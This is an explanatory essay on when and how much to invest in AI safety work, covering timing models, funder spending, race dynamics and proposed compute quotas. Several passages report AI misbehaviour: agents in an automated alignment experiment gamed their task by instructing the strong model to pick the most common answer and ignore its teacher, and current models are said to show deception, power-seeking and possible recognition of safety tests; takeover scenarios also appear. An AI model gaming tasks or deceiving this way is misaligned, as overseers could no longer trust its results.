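In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work on two versions of the AI safety problem. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives soon, meaning within 20 years, or by about 2035. In the other, it arrives during the 50 years after that. Almost everyone he knew of thought the later period much more likely, which seems a good reason to prepare for it. The argument for preparing for the earlier one is that only today's researchers can help if AI arrives soon. If it arrives late, many more people will have had time to work on the problem, and under the logarithmic rule each extra unit of work then adds less.

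His first model puts this into a ratio. Let $v$ be the value of a little extra work today, for AI that arrives soon ($S$) or later ($L$):

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that AI arrives in that period, $n$ is how relevant today's work is to the problem in that form, and $r$ is the total research people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. The last fraction has the later problem's $r$ in the numerator because the next unit of research is less useful when the total is larger.

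Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival to chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total research by the time of need, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Past research, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

The medians give a ratio of $0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$, so extra work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, although the researchers thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

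This model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming that research attracts more research, so that adding 1 percent to all past work on a problem keeps the total 1 percent higher from then on. The date of arrival then no longer matters, and extra work does more good on whichever problem has had less work so far. That gives $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$, which slightly favours preparing for a late arrival.

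He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other. The inputs are too uncertain to support a more precise conclusion. The first model gives 0.12 using everybody's lowest estimate and 153 using everybody's highest.

More than half of the early period has now passed. Someone who thinks both periods equally likely and keeps the other medians gets a ratio of 15 from the first model and 3 from the second. The 3 is probably too high, because most of the research done since 2015 concerns systems that already exist, so the late problem no longer has three times as much research devoted to it. Still, the case for preparing for an early arrival has become stronger.

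Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect the possibility of advanced AI arriving early partly because they hate looking silly. Someone may reasonably give early arrival a 1 percent chance and spend 20 years preparing for it, but there is a 99 percent chance that those years will look wasted afterwards.

### What later researchers will know

The philosopher Toby Ord had argued for a different order of work. According to Cotton-Barratt's summary, Ord's considerations mostly favour starting with work that improves or expands later research, such as choosing the field's direction and recruiting people. They favour leaving most research on specific problems until researchers can see what those problems are.

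Ord's advice suits a distant danger. Someone who recruits three researchers adds more than one researcher could, and a field that starts in a good direction wastes less effort. But recruitment can take decades to produce results, so, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, it helps little if AI comes soon. Because nobody knows when AI will come, he recommended doing more early research on specific problems than Ord's considerations alone would suggest.

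The best argument for waiting is that later researchers will be able to study the actual systems. In 2015, nobody could run experiments on how an advanced model might recognise a safety test, because no such model existed. A graduate student can now run them on a model that anyone can download.

The Center for AI Safety accepts that safety research becomes more relevant as models improve, but thinks the difference in relevance between research now and research later has shrunk. Language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, so studying them should teach researchers something about their successors. The Center adds that research on benchmarks can stay useful even if people start building AI differently, since a test can measure a system's behavior without depending on how the system works inside. This is true only if newer models don't recognise the tests as tests.

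### The research discount rate

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a year of research done in 2027 adds as much to the 2035 total as a year done in 2030. The earlier year is worth more only if the danger might arrive between 2027 and 2030, or if the work leads other people to do more research.

A research discount rate is the share of its value that a year of research loses if it starts a year later. The Center for AI Safety bases its rate mostly on the second reason. Machine learning topics often grow exponentially at first, and a newcomer has far more influence in a field of 3 people than in a field of 300. The Center guesses that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a model computes, would now have 20 percent more researchers if it had started a year earlier. It therefore uses a rate of 20 percent and considers 30 percent plausible.

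Over eight years, a rate of 20 percent makes a large difference. One research year today is worth as much as

$$\frac{1}{0.8^8} \approx 6$$

research years that start in eight years' time. Someone who thinks that research gains 20 percent in value with each year of delay gets

$$\frac{1}{1.2^8} \approx 0.23$$

instead. Eight years is roughly how long a student halfway through an American degree needs to finish a doctorate. So two people who agree about everything else can differ 26-fold on the value of that student's future research relative to research done now.

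The Center's figure roughly matches what Cotton-Barratt's second model implies. If the total amount of AI safety research ever done grows by 21 percent a year, the rate at which technical staff have grown, then a research year added next year increases that total by a proportion 17 percent smaller than one added now. But this holds only while past research makes the field grow. In 2026 much of the growth comes from donors with new fortunes, who would probably have hired people anyway. A newcomer to interpretability also joins a subject that already has hundreds of papers.

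The chance that the danger arrives first matters more today. Suppose the danger has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year, after which further research is useless, and that a year's delay also reduces the value of research by 11 percent through lost followers. The discount rate is then 20 percent. If better knowledge of real systems makes research 10 percent more useful each year, the rate falls to 12 percent. With that gain still included, raising the yearly chance of arrival to 30 percent raises the rate to 31 percent.

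### When should funders spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examines how quickly donors should spend their money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can. In the paper's model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion at the start. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence both add to the world's preparedness, but each extra dollar spent in a given year adds less than the one before.

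In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve based on preparedness when AGI arrives. Early and late gains in preparedness barely raise that chance, while gains in the middle raise it a lot. The funder knows only how likely each arrival date is. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the best overall chance of success. Cook and Corlouer repeated this search for three views of when AGI would probably arrive and three of how hard safety is.

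| Difficulty of safety | Half of the probability by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The figures are the approximate shares of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3 percent, so they recommended spending more in every case. About half of the recommended spending would go to research and half to influence.

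Difficulty has opposite effects at the two ends of the table because the curve is S-shaped. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does best to save until there is enough money to reach the curve's steep middle, but if AGI is near, there is no time to save.

The gains from better timing are modest. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the best plan raises the chance of success by about 15 percent compared with spending 4 percent of capital a year, for example from 20 percent to 23 percent. More starting capital helps more, but ten times as much only about doubles the chance of success.

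Cook and Corlouer stressed that the inputs were their own guesses. One reader thought the approach roughly right for a funder who controls the entire budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a late warning that AGI is close depended on the unit used to count the money. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending. The reader added that with several funders, each has to guess how the others will respond, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

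FTX, whose foundation Cook and Corlouer named in October 2022 as one of the two main funders, collapsed within weeks. Their most extreme case was a 2030 median, which many people now find reasonable. In dollars, yearly spending has also passed their highest recommendation, which was 35% of $4 billion, or $1.4 billion. The main donors expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

Donors may still be spending too slowly by the model's standard, because their capital has grown too. If $1.8 billion is between 5 and 35 percent of what they have set aside for AI safety, the total is between $5 billion and $36 billion. Nobody has published the true figure, and it could be higher now that Anthropic's shares are trading. The model also assumes that donors can always find another project that is only slightly worse than the last. That assumption is the weakest part of the model in 2026, because grantmakers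 are short of founders and mentors.

### Will a richer world buy more safety?

Early donors might also hold back because they expect society to spend more later. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) gives an economic reason to expect this. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and scientists from making goods to making the world safe. In the paper's model, the yearly risk of catastrophe may therefore rise at first and fall later. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have found a similar one in models of pollution.

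A simpler version, *Existential Risk and Growth* by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), shows how this works. Technology has a level $A$, which also sets the most that people could consume. They choose to consume only a fraction $x$ of it and give up the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe per year is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

In the simulation, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the full amount, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was, $x$ halves, which divides that doubled risk by four and leaves it at half its original level.

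Humanity's chance of long-run survival depends on the sum of the risk over all years, and faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Stopping growth would not protect humanity, because even a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and no chance of surviving forever. In the simulation, the annual risk starts at 0.1 percent today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year jump in technology skips a decade of risk, about 1.1 percent in total, and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

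This result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value slowly, people never give up enough consumption for safety, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The result also requires all technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival can drop to zero. If AI capabilities advance faster than safety research, the situation looks more like this example than like all technology speeding up together.

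The danger may also come from inventing new technologies rather than from living with them. In that case, speeding up development brings the same risks forward without removing any, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this can raise or lower total risk. The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) still concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

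Their planner also decides for everyone, which no government can do. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could keep safety spending from rising, and that AI systems might lock in their values before people notice the danger. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the first version of Aschenbrenner's paper, finds several common objections to the paper weak, but others strong enough that readers shouldn't change their views much because of it.

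The 2024 model is of limited use for deciding when to do research. People in its simulation sacrifice nothing for safety until about 25 years from now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing and attribute it to the simple risk formula. Safety in that version also means giving up consumption in the same year, so nobody can do research early and have the results ready when the danger comes. If society will spend far more on safety once it is richer, an extra dollar now is worth less against late dangers, but no less against early ones.

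### Which research will AI speed up first?

In all of these models, people do the research, at a roughly constant speed. If AI systems take over much of it, the order in which they learn to do different kinds of research could matter more than the number of people now in the field.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post from January 2026, tries to forecast whether AI will speed up capability research or alignment research first. It describes one world in which AI speeds up capability research tenfold in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032, and another in which alignment research speeds up first. The second world is much safer, because researchers solve the problems before anyone urgently needs the solutions.

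To judge which world is more likely, the post scores five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means that AI can speed up the work most easily. The final scores combine the author's own judgement with ratings from three AI models. The two factors with the most weight are whether researchers can easily tell success from failure and whether progress needs labour more than computing power. The second matters because extra AI workers help little if every experiment has to wait for chips.

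| Research area | Clear feedback | Needs labour more than computing power | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| AI control | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| **Safety average** | 3.43 | 8.07 | 5.21 |
| Better pre-training methods | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
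| Better post-training methods | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Making and selecting training data | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Cheaper training and use of models | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| **Capability average** | 7.50 | 4.45 | 6.45 |

The forecast is therefore that AI will speed up most capability research before safety research. Capability researchers can usually measure their progress, whereas alignment theorists may not know for years whether an idea is any good. This difference favours capability research, and the need for labour favours safety almost as strongly. The need for labour would have to be given more than twice its present weight for the safety areas to come out ahead on average.

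One commenter objected that capability research may slow down as AI improves, because testing whether a new system handles week-long tasks well takes weeks, while many alignment experiments need only tasks of minutes or hours. The author was willing to defer on this point. The forecast took about a week to produce, and its author asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. It is most useful for showing what the answer depends on.

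### How well do models choose experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures two research skills beyond writing code: how well AI models decide which experiments to run and what they conclude from the results. The model only describes experiments, and a second AI system, always the same one, writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task serves as the standard.

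The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it matched the best expert's result in less than half the computing time. With only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

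Progress looks slower when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing time used. That quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent speed-up. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a component that was absent from published work. The human experts produced none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. But the best experts measured how much results vary by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely did so.

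These tasks suit AI unusually well because each has a clear score that takes minutes to calculate, and nobody has to choose which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Much alignment research is like the tasks without a scoring method, because nobody has a reliable way to score whether a very capable system is safe.

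*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the judgement that *TasteVal* leaves out. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced safety researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and most models did little better than chance. Other researchers agreed with the experienced researchers' answers about 77 percent of the time.

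So models that beat experts at running experiments are still worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since *TasteVal* scores real outcomes and *TASTE* scores agreement with human opinion, which may be wrong. The researchers themselves often disagreed, and their agreement was only about 53 percent before they discussed the proposals.

### AI systems that do alignment research

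Two experiments in 2026 gave AI agents real alignment problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested how well agents could find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after 800 hours of work in total, which cost about $18,000.

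The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had used to develop it. But when Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of the successful ideas to a full-size commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They suspect they applied it badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents worked with.

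The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and instructed the strong model to pick it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result, but they might have missed it on a problem without a clear score.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the test to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept what worked. For all ten failures, models trained with the top method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

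For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The fuller paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The team also did not check whether the gains persist after heavy further training.

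Together the two experiments are good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research when success is measured by a benchmark. That includes a significant part of the field, but Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less neat, and that alignment research often has "fuzzier" problems than capability research.

### What a unit of effort means when AI does the work

Anthropic's agents cost about $22 an hour, or $44,000 for a research year of 2,000 hours. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, not counting chips for training. Their human researchers cost $150 an hour, or $300,000 a year.

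Agent hours and human hours aren't equivalent, though. In the April experiment, the two people worked perhaps a combined 110 hours, if they kept to eight-hour days, and the agents worked 800. Comparing them fairly would require a conversion rate, like the Center for AI Safety's weights for scientists and students, and the rate would vary enormously by task. An agent hour may be worth more than an expert's on a problem with a good benchmark, but very little for judging research proposals.

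The difference affects which human research is worth doing now. Suppose people have done 5,000 research years on safety problems whose answers are easy to check and 5,000 on problems whose answers are hard to check. Suppose also that before the danger arrives, AI adds the equivalent of 100,000 years to the first group and 1,000 to the second.

| | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems |
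|---|---|---|
| Human research years | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI research years, adjusted for quality | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| What one more human year adds to the total | 1 part in 105,000 | 1 part in 6,000 |

If the two groups are equally important and returns are logarithmic, another year of human research does 17.5 times as much good on the hard-to-check problems. The numbers are invented, but any large imbalance in effort would also favor those problems. The argument fails if the danger arrives before AI has done much of the work on the easier-to-check problems, because human progress on them would then still matter.

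Leaving the hard-to-check problems to AI as well would be risky. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such problems are everywhere in alignment research, and that AI agents would make more undetected, systematic errors on them than people do. Training the agents on human feedback wouldn't solve this, because a person's approval doesn't show that the work is correct. A company might then release a dangerous system based on many studies with the same mistake. The paper suggests either training agents on problems that people can check and hoping the skill carries over, or breaking hard problems into parts that people can check. Researchers have yet to show that either works reliably.

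Checking therefore becomes the limiting step. For one alignment failure, Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 150 methods in at most two days. A person who spent a day examining each would need 150 working days. With a trustworthy benchmark, that person could examine only the highest-scoring method, but somebody has to build the benchmark and make sure the agents can't cheat on it. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to replace finding ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

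The January forecast recommends further preparations that people could start now. They could write detailed research proposals for AI systems to carry out, publish notes on failed experiments, and build small models with known flaws on which to test new methods. These are closer to Ord's early groundwork than to ordinary research, but their deadline is much nearer, since they are most useful before companies hand alignment research over to AI. The forecast also suggests that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times faster, that month would produce as much as ten months at today's pace.

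## How much should AI companies devote to safety, and why might they choose too little?

A company that reserved each new model for safety research for a month would fall a month behind its rivals in putting new models to other uses. Companies face the same tradeoff whenever they divide staff and chips between safety and capability. Outsiders have only scattered figures on how companies divide them.

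### Staff, publications and chips

The September 2025 tally of safety organisations listed 40 technical staff at Anthropic. This figure doesn't show what share of the company's researchers work on safety, because the tally leaves out people who work on capability, and some engineers do both.

Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety. The study counted publications above 50% as safety research, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

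The share of posts about safety fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The decline at Anthropic surprised the author, who concluded that the company's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. Someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

This is weak evidence about effort. Anthropic published about 17 posts a year, so a single post moves its yearly share by about six percentage points. Its share may have fallen only because its product teams began to write more, as the author acknowledges. The levels also can't be compared across companies, because Google DeepMind's index lists ordinary papers, while the other two companies choose what to feature on their blogs.

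In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its own research computing power from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only that week and relies on best-effort labels.

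Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power must be smaller than its share of the computing power used for research. Gan calculates from the documents Anthropic filed before selling its shares that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. If research took the other 73 percent, safety got about 4 percent of the total. The figure is probably lower, because some of the 73 percent served free users and Anthropic's own staff.

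Outsiders can't tell whether the week in July was typical or which projects counted as safety. Anthropic's filing describes its chips as one pool, which the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". For OpenAI, Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of its spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, but those figures don't separate safety research from capability research.

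### A safety project that neither company will pay for

Suppose two AI companies are worth $600 billion each. A catastrophe would make both worthless and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. Either company can carry out a safety project that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

The project costs $1 billion and is worth $20 billion to the rest of the world and $0.6 billion to each of the two companies. The total benefit is about 21 times the cost, but a company that pays for the project alone loses $0.4 billion. If both companies did such a project, each would spend $1 billion and gain $1.2 billion from the lower risk, a net gain of $0.2 billion. But each would gain more, $0.6 billion, by leaving the work to the other.

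Delay makes this much worse. Suppose the project also delays a company's next model by a month, which moves $3 billion of business to the rival unless the rival waits too. The table shows what one company gains or loses, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival does its project | Rival skips its project |
|---|---|---|
| Company does its project | +0.2 | −3.4 |
| Company skips its project | +3.6 | 0 |

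The company is $3.4 billion better off skipping the project, whatever the rival does. Without the race, it would be only $0.4 billion better off, which a government could offset with a modest subsidy. Because of the race, the government would have to pay more than eight times as much or make both companies wait.

These numbers are invented, but economists have modelled the same forces. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan divides the pressure to race into three parts: how heavily a company discounts the future, the danger it imposes on others, and the prize for winning.

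### What the race models find

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the company down.

If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a company that stopped would still face the danger from its rivals' systems. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number.

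In the model, some policies that sound odd for a competitive industry can improve welfare in some circumstances. These include mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments, and a cautious public developer that joins the race. However, each company chooses its split only once, so it can't respond when a rival slows down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. In its model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate that neither company controls. Once the more advanced company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the danger doesn't fall as the gap widens.

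The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Let $m$ be the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race, and let $g$ be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Pacing reduces profit growth from $m$ to $gm$. Starting level with each other and with safety, both companies earn more by pacing if the effective danger from racing, per year, is greater than

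$$(1-g)\,m$$

For example, suppose racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing then lowers growth by 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance of disaster from racing is below 5 percent, both companies prefer to race, even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down. The model includes only the companies' own lost profits, so harm to everyone else does not affect their decision.

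Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its plan alone. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so each company may race only because it expects the other to. A credible promise could then change the outcome without changing either company's profits.

Faster safety progress favours pacing over racing, so safety research can help companies slow down as well as make their systems less dangerous. But racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company whose newest systems stay hidden for some time before release can build a lead before its rival notices. Publishing internal capabilities, or letting outside inspectors see them, would reduce the temptation to race ahead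 in secret.

Both models show why asking each company to be responsible may fail even if every company would prefer a slower race, but neither measures how dangerous today's race is.

### Why companies invest anyway

Customers give AI companies their most dependable reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the developer profits from improving it. Competition among the customer firms generally increases this investment, and a subsidy increases it further, at public expense. The model assumes all the customer firms are alike.

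AI companies have a commercial reason to prevent failures that customers notice and will pay to avoid. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether a model ten times more capable would escape control, because most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers.

The threat of lawsuits has a similar limit. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that President Trump and others point to civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products. Liability works well for harms a company can afford to pay for. In the two-company example, a company worth $600 billion couldn't pay for $20 trillion of damage. It would lose everything it had, but the example already counts that loss. Legal penalties imposed for carelessness before any disaster would do more to encourage safety.

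Companies can also compete for a reputation for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Employees also press companies on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since given talks to its staff. He told Mills that people at the AI companies constantly debate whether they should stop.

Mills, however, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over five years. Developers have to earn a return on that money and keep customers from moving to cheaper models that anyone can download. Companies also gain reputation from safety work that outsiders can see, which may differ from the work that matters most.

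### Proposed minimum shares

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. If that target applied to computing power, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of research to more than five times the 6 percent it estimated for July. The gap in money could be smaller, because some safety research relies more on people than on chips, and the target also includes spending on ethical use. A fixed share makes safety spending grow with capability spending, but a company can also meet it by relabeling existing projects.

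OpenAI had made a more specific promise in 2023. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pledge didn't count computing power acquired later, so it could amount to a much smaller share of the total. For example, if the company's computing power doubled every year and it set aside a fifth of the original amount in each of the four years, the pledge would cover only about 5 percent of its computing power over the whole period.

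In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. Both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A company that runs all its chips as one pool can let such a promise lapse without outsiders noticing, unless someone has the right to inspect its accounts.

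The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the American government require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The large customer share would let companies keep earning money while limiting how fast they can develop new models.

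Safety and capability work overlap, so an official would struggle to check whether a company had labelled its research honestly. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share for capability research would be paying for findings its competitors could use. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety non-profits, which often lack it.

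If safety researchers must publish their code, a company may keep them away from its most advanced methods, and they may end up studying systems that differ from the ones that matter. So the forecasters would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, which is low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research. They would let companies keep some things secret, such as details of a model's design, and would raise the minimum once the rules worked.

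The forecasters would prefer to limit risk directly and regard the shares as an imperfect substitute. Under a risk limit, independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling, perhaps 1 percent a month. The forecasters call that ceiling enormously high. By comparison, American regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A risk limit would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for slowing down, but it would depend on estimates that companies would lobby to lower.

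### Who should give up the computing power?

The AI Futures Project illustrates its risk ceiling with a scenario in which eighteen months pass between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In this scenario, if development proceeds at full speed, AI has a 75 percent chance of taking over irreversibly during that time. With good regulation, the chance falls to 40 percent.

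In Gan's model of this scenario, the company starts with the reference split of its computing power: 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and a regulator wants more of it to go to safety.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion. At the starting share, eight months of it cut the danger by half. If $s$ is the share of computing power used for safety, the company learns at a speed of

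$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

relative to the start. Half the learning continues whatever the share, for instance from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Raising safety from 5 to 14.8 percent therefore speeds up learning by 36 percent, although it nearly triples the computing power.

Taking chips from capability research slows it less than proportionally, and taking them from customers doesn't change its pace. Halving capability research's share of chips cuts its pace to 71 percent of what it was and delays the final stage by 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if the total number of chips weren't growing.

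Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If customers give up all the extra chips, the best results are as follows.

| Use of computing power | Share for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
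| Up to eleven changes | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety work does more good because its results protect against everything that comes later. It also takes less away from customers. The company has fewer chips and weaker models at the start, so each percentage point of computing power it diverts to safety would have provided customers with fewer services.

Whether capability research should also give up chips depends on what happens after the 18 months. Once a company no longer needs capability research, it can give those chips to customers. Slowing the research delays both this handover and the arrival of better models, so customers lose a lot if they can use most of the freed chips. In Gan's main case, the chips for extra safety should come only from customers if customers end up with more than 63.5 percent of the chips, and partly from capability research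 if they end up with less.

The table compares the two sources by how much danger they remove for each unit of service that customers lose.

| Customers' eventual share of chips | Taking chips from customers | Taking chips from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The threshold depends on the share of chips the company already devotes to capability research. If that share is above about 64 percent, capability research is the better source of chips for extra safety research, whatever customers can use later, because taking a percentage point from a large share causes less delay. In early 2026, Anthropic devoted at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on this, Gan concludes that extra safety research should come out of capability research. The conclusion is tentative, since free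 users and internal work account for an unknown part of the 73 percent.

A larger safety budget also strengthens the case for taking chips from capability research instead of customer services, because the more services customers lose, the more they value those that remain. Once customers have to give up more than about 30 percent of their services, capability research becomes the better source, even if customers could use every chip taken from it.

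### Where the 75 percent comes from

The 75 percent starting probability is an input to Gan's model. The AI Futures Project offered it "for the sake of example", and Gan doesn't treat it as an estimate. In the model, the same early safety work lowers a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent, and lowers one of 10 percent to about 5 percent.

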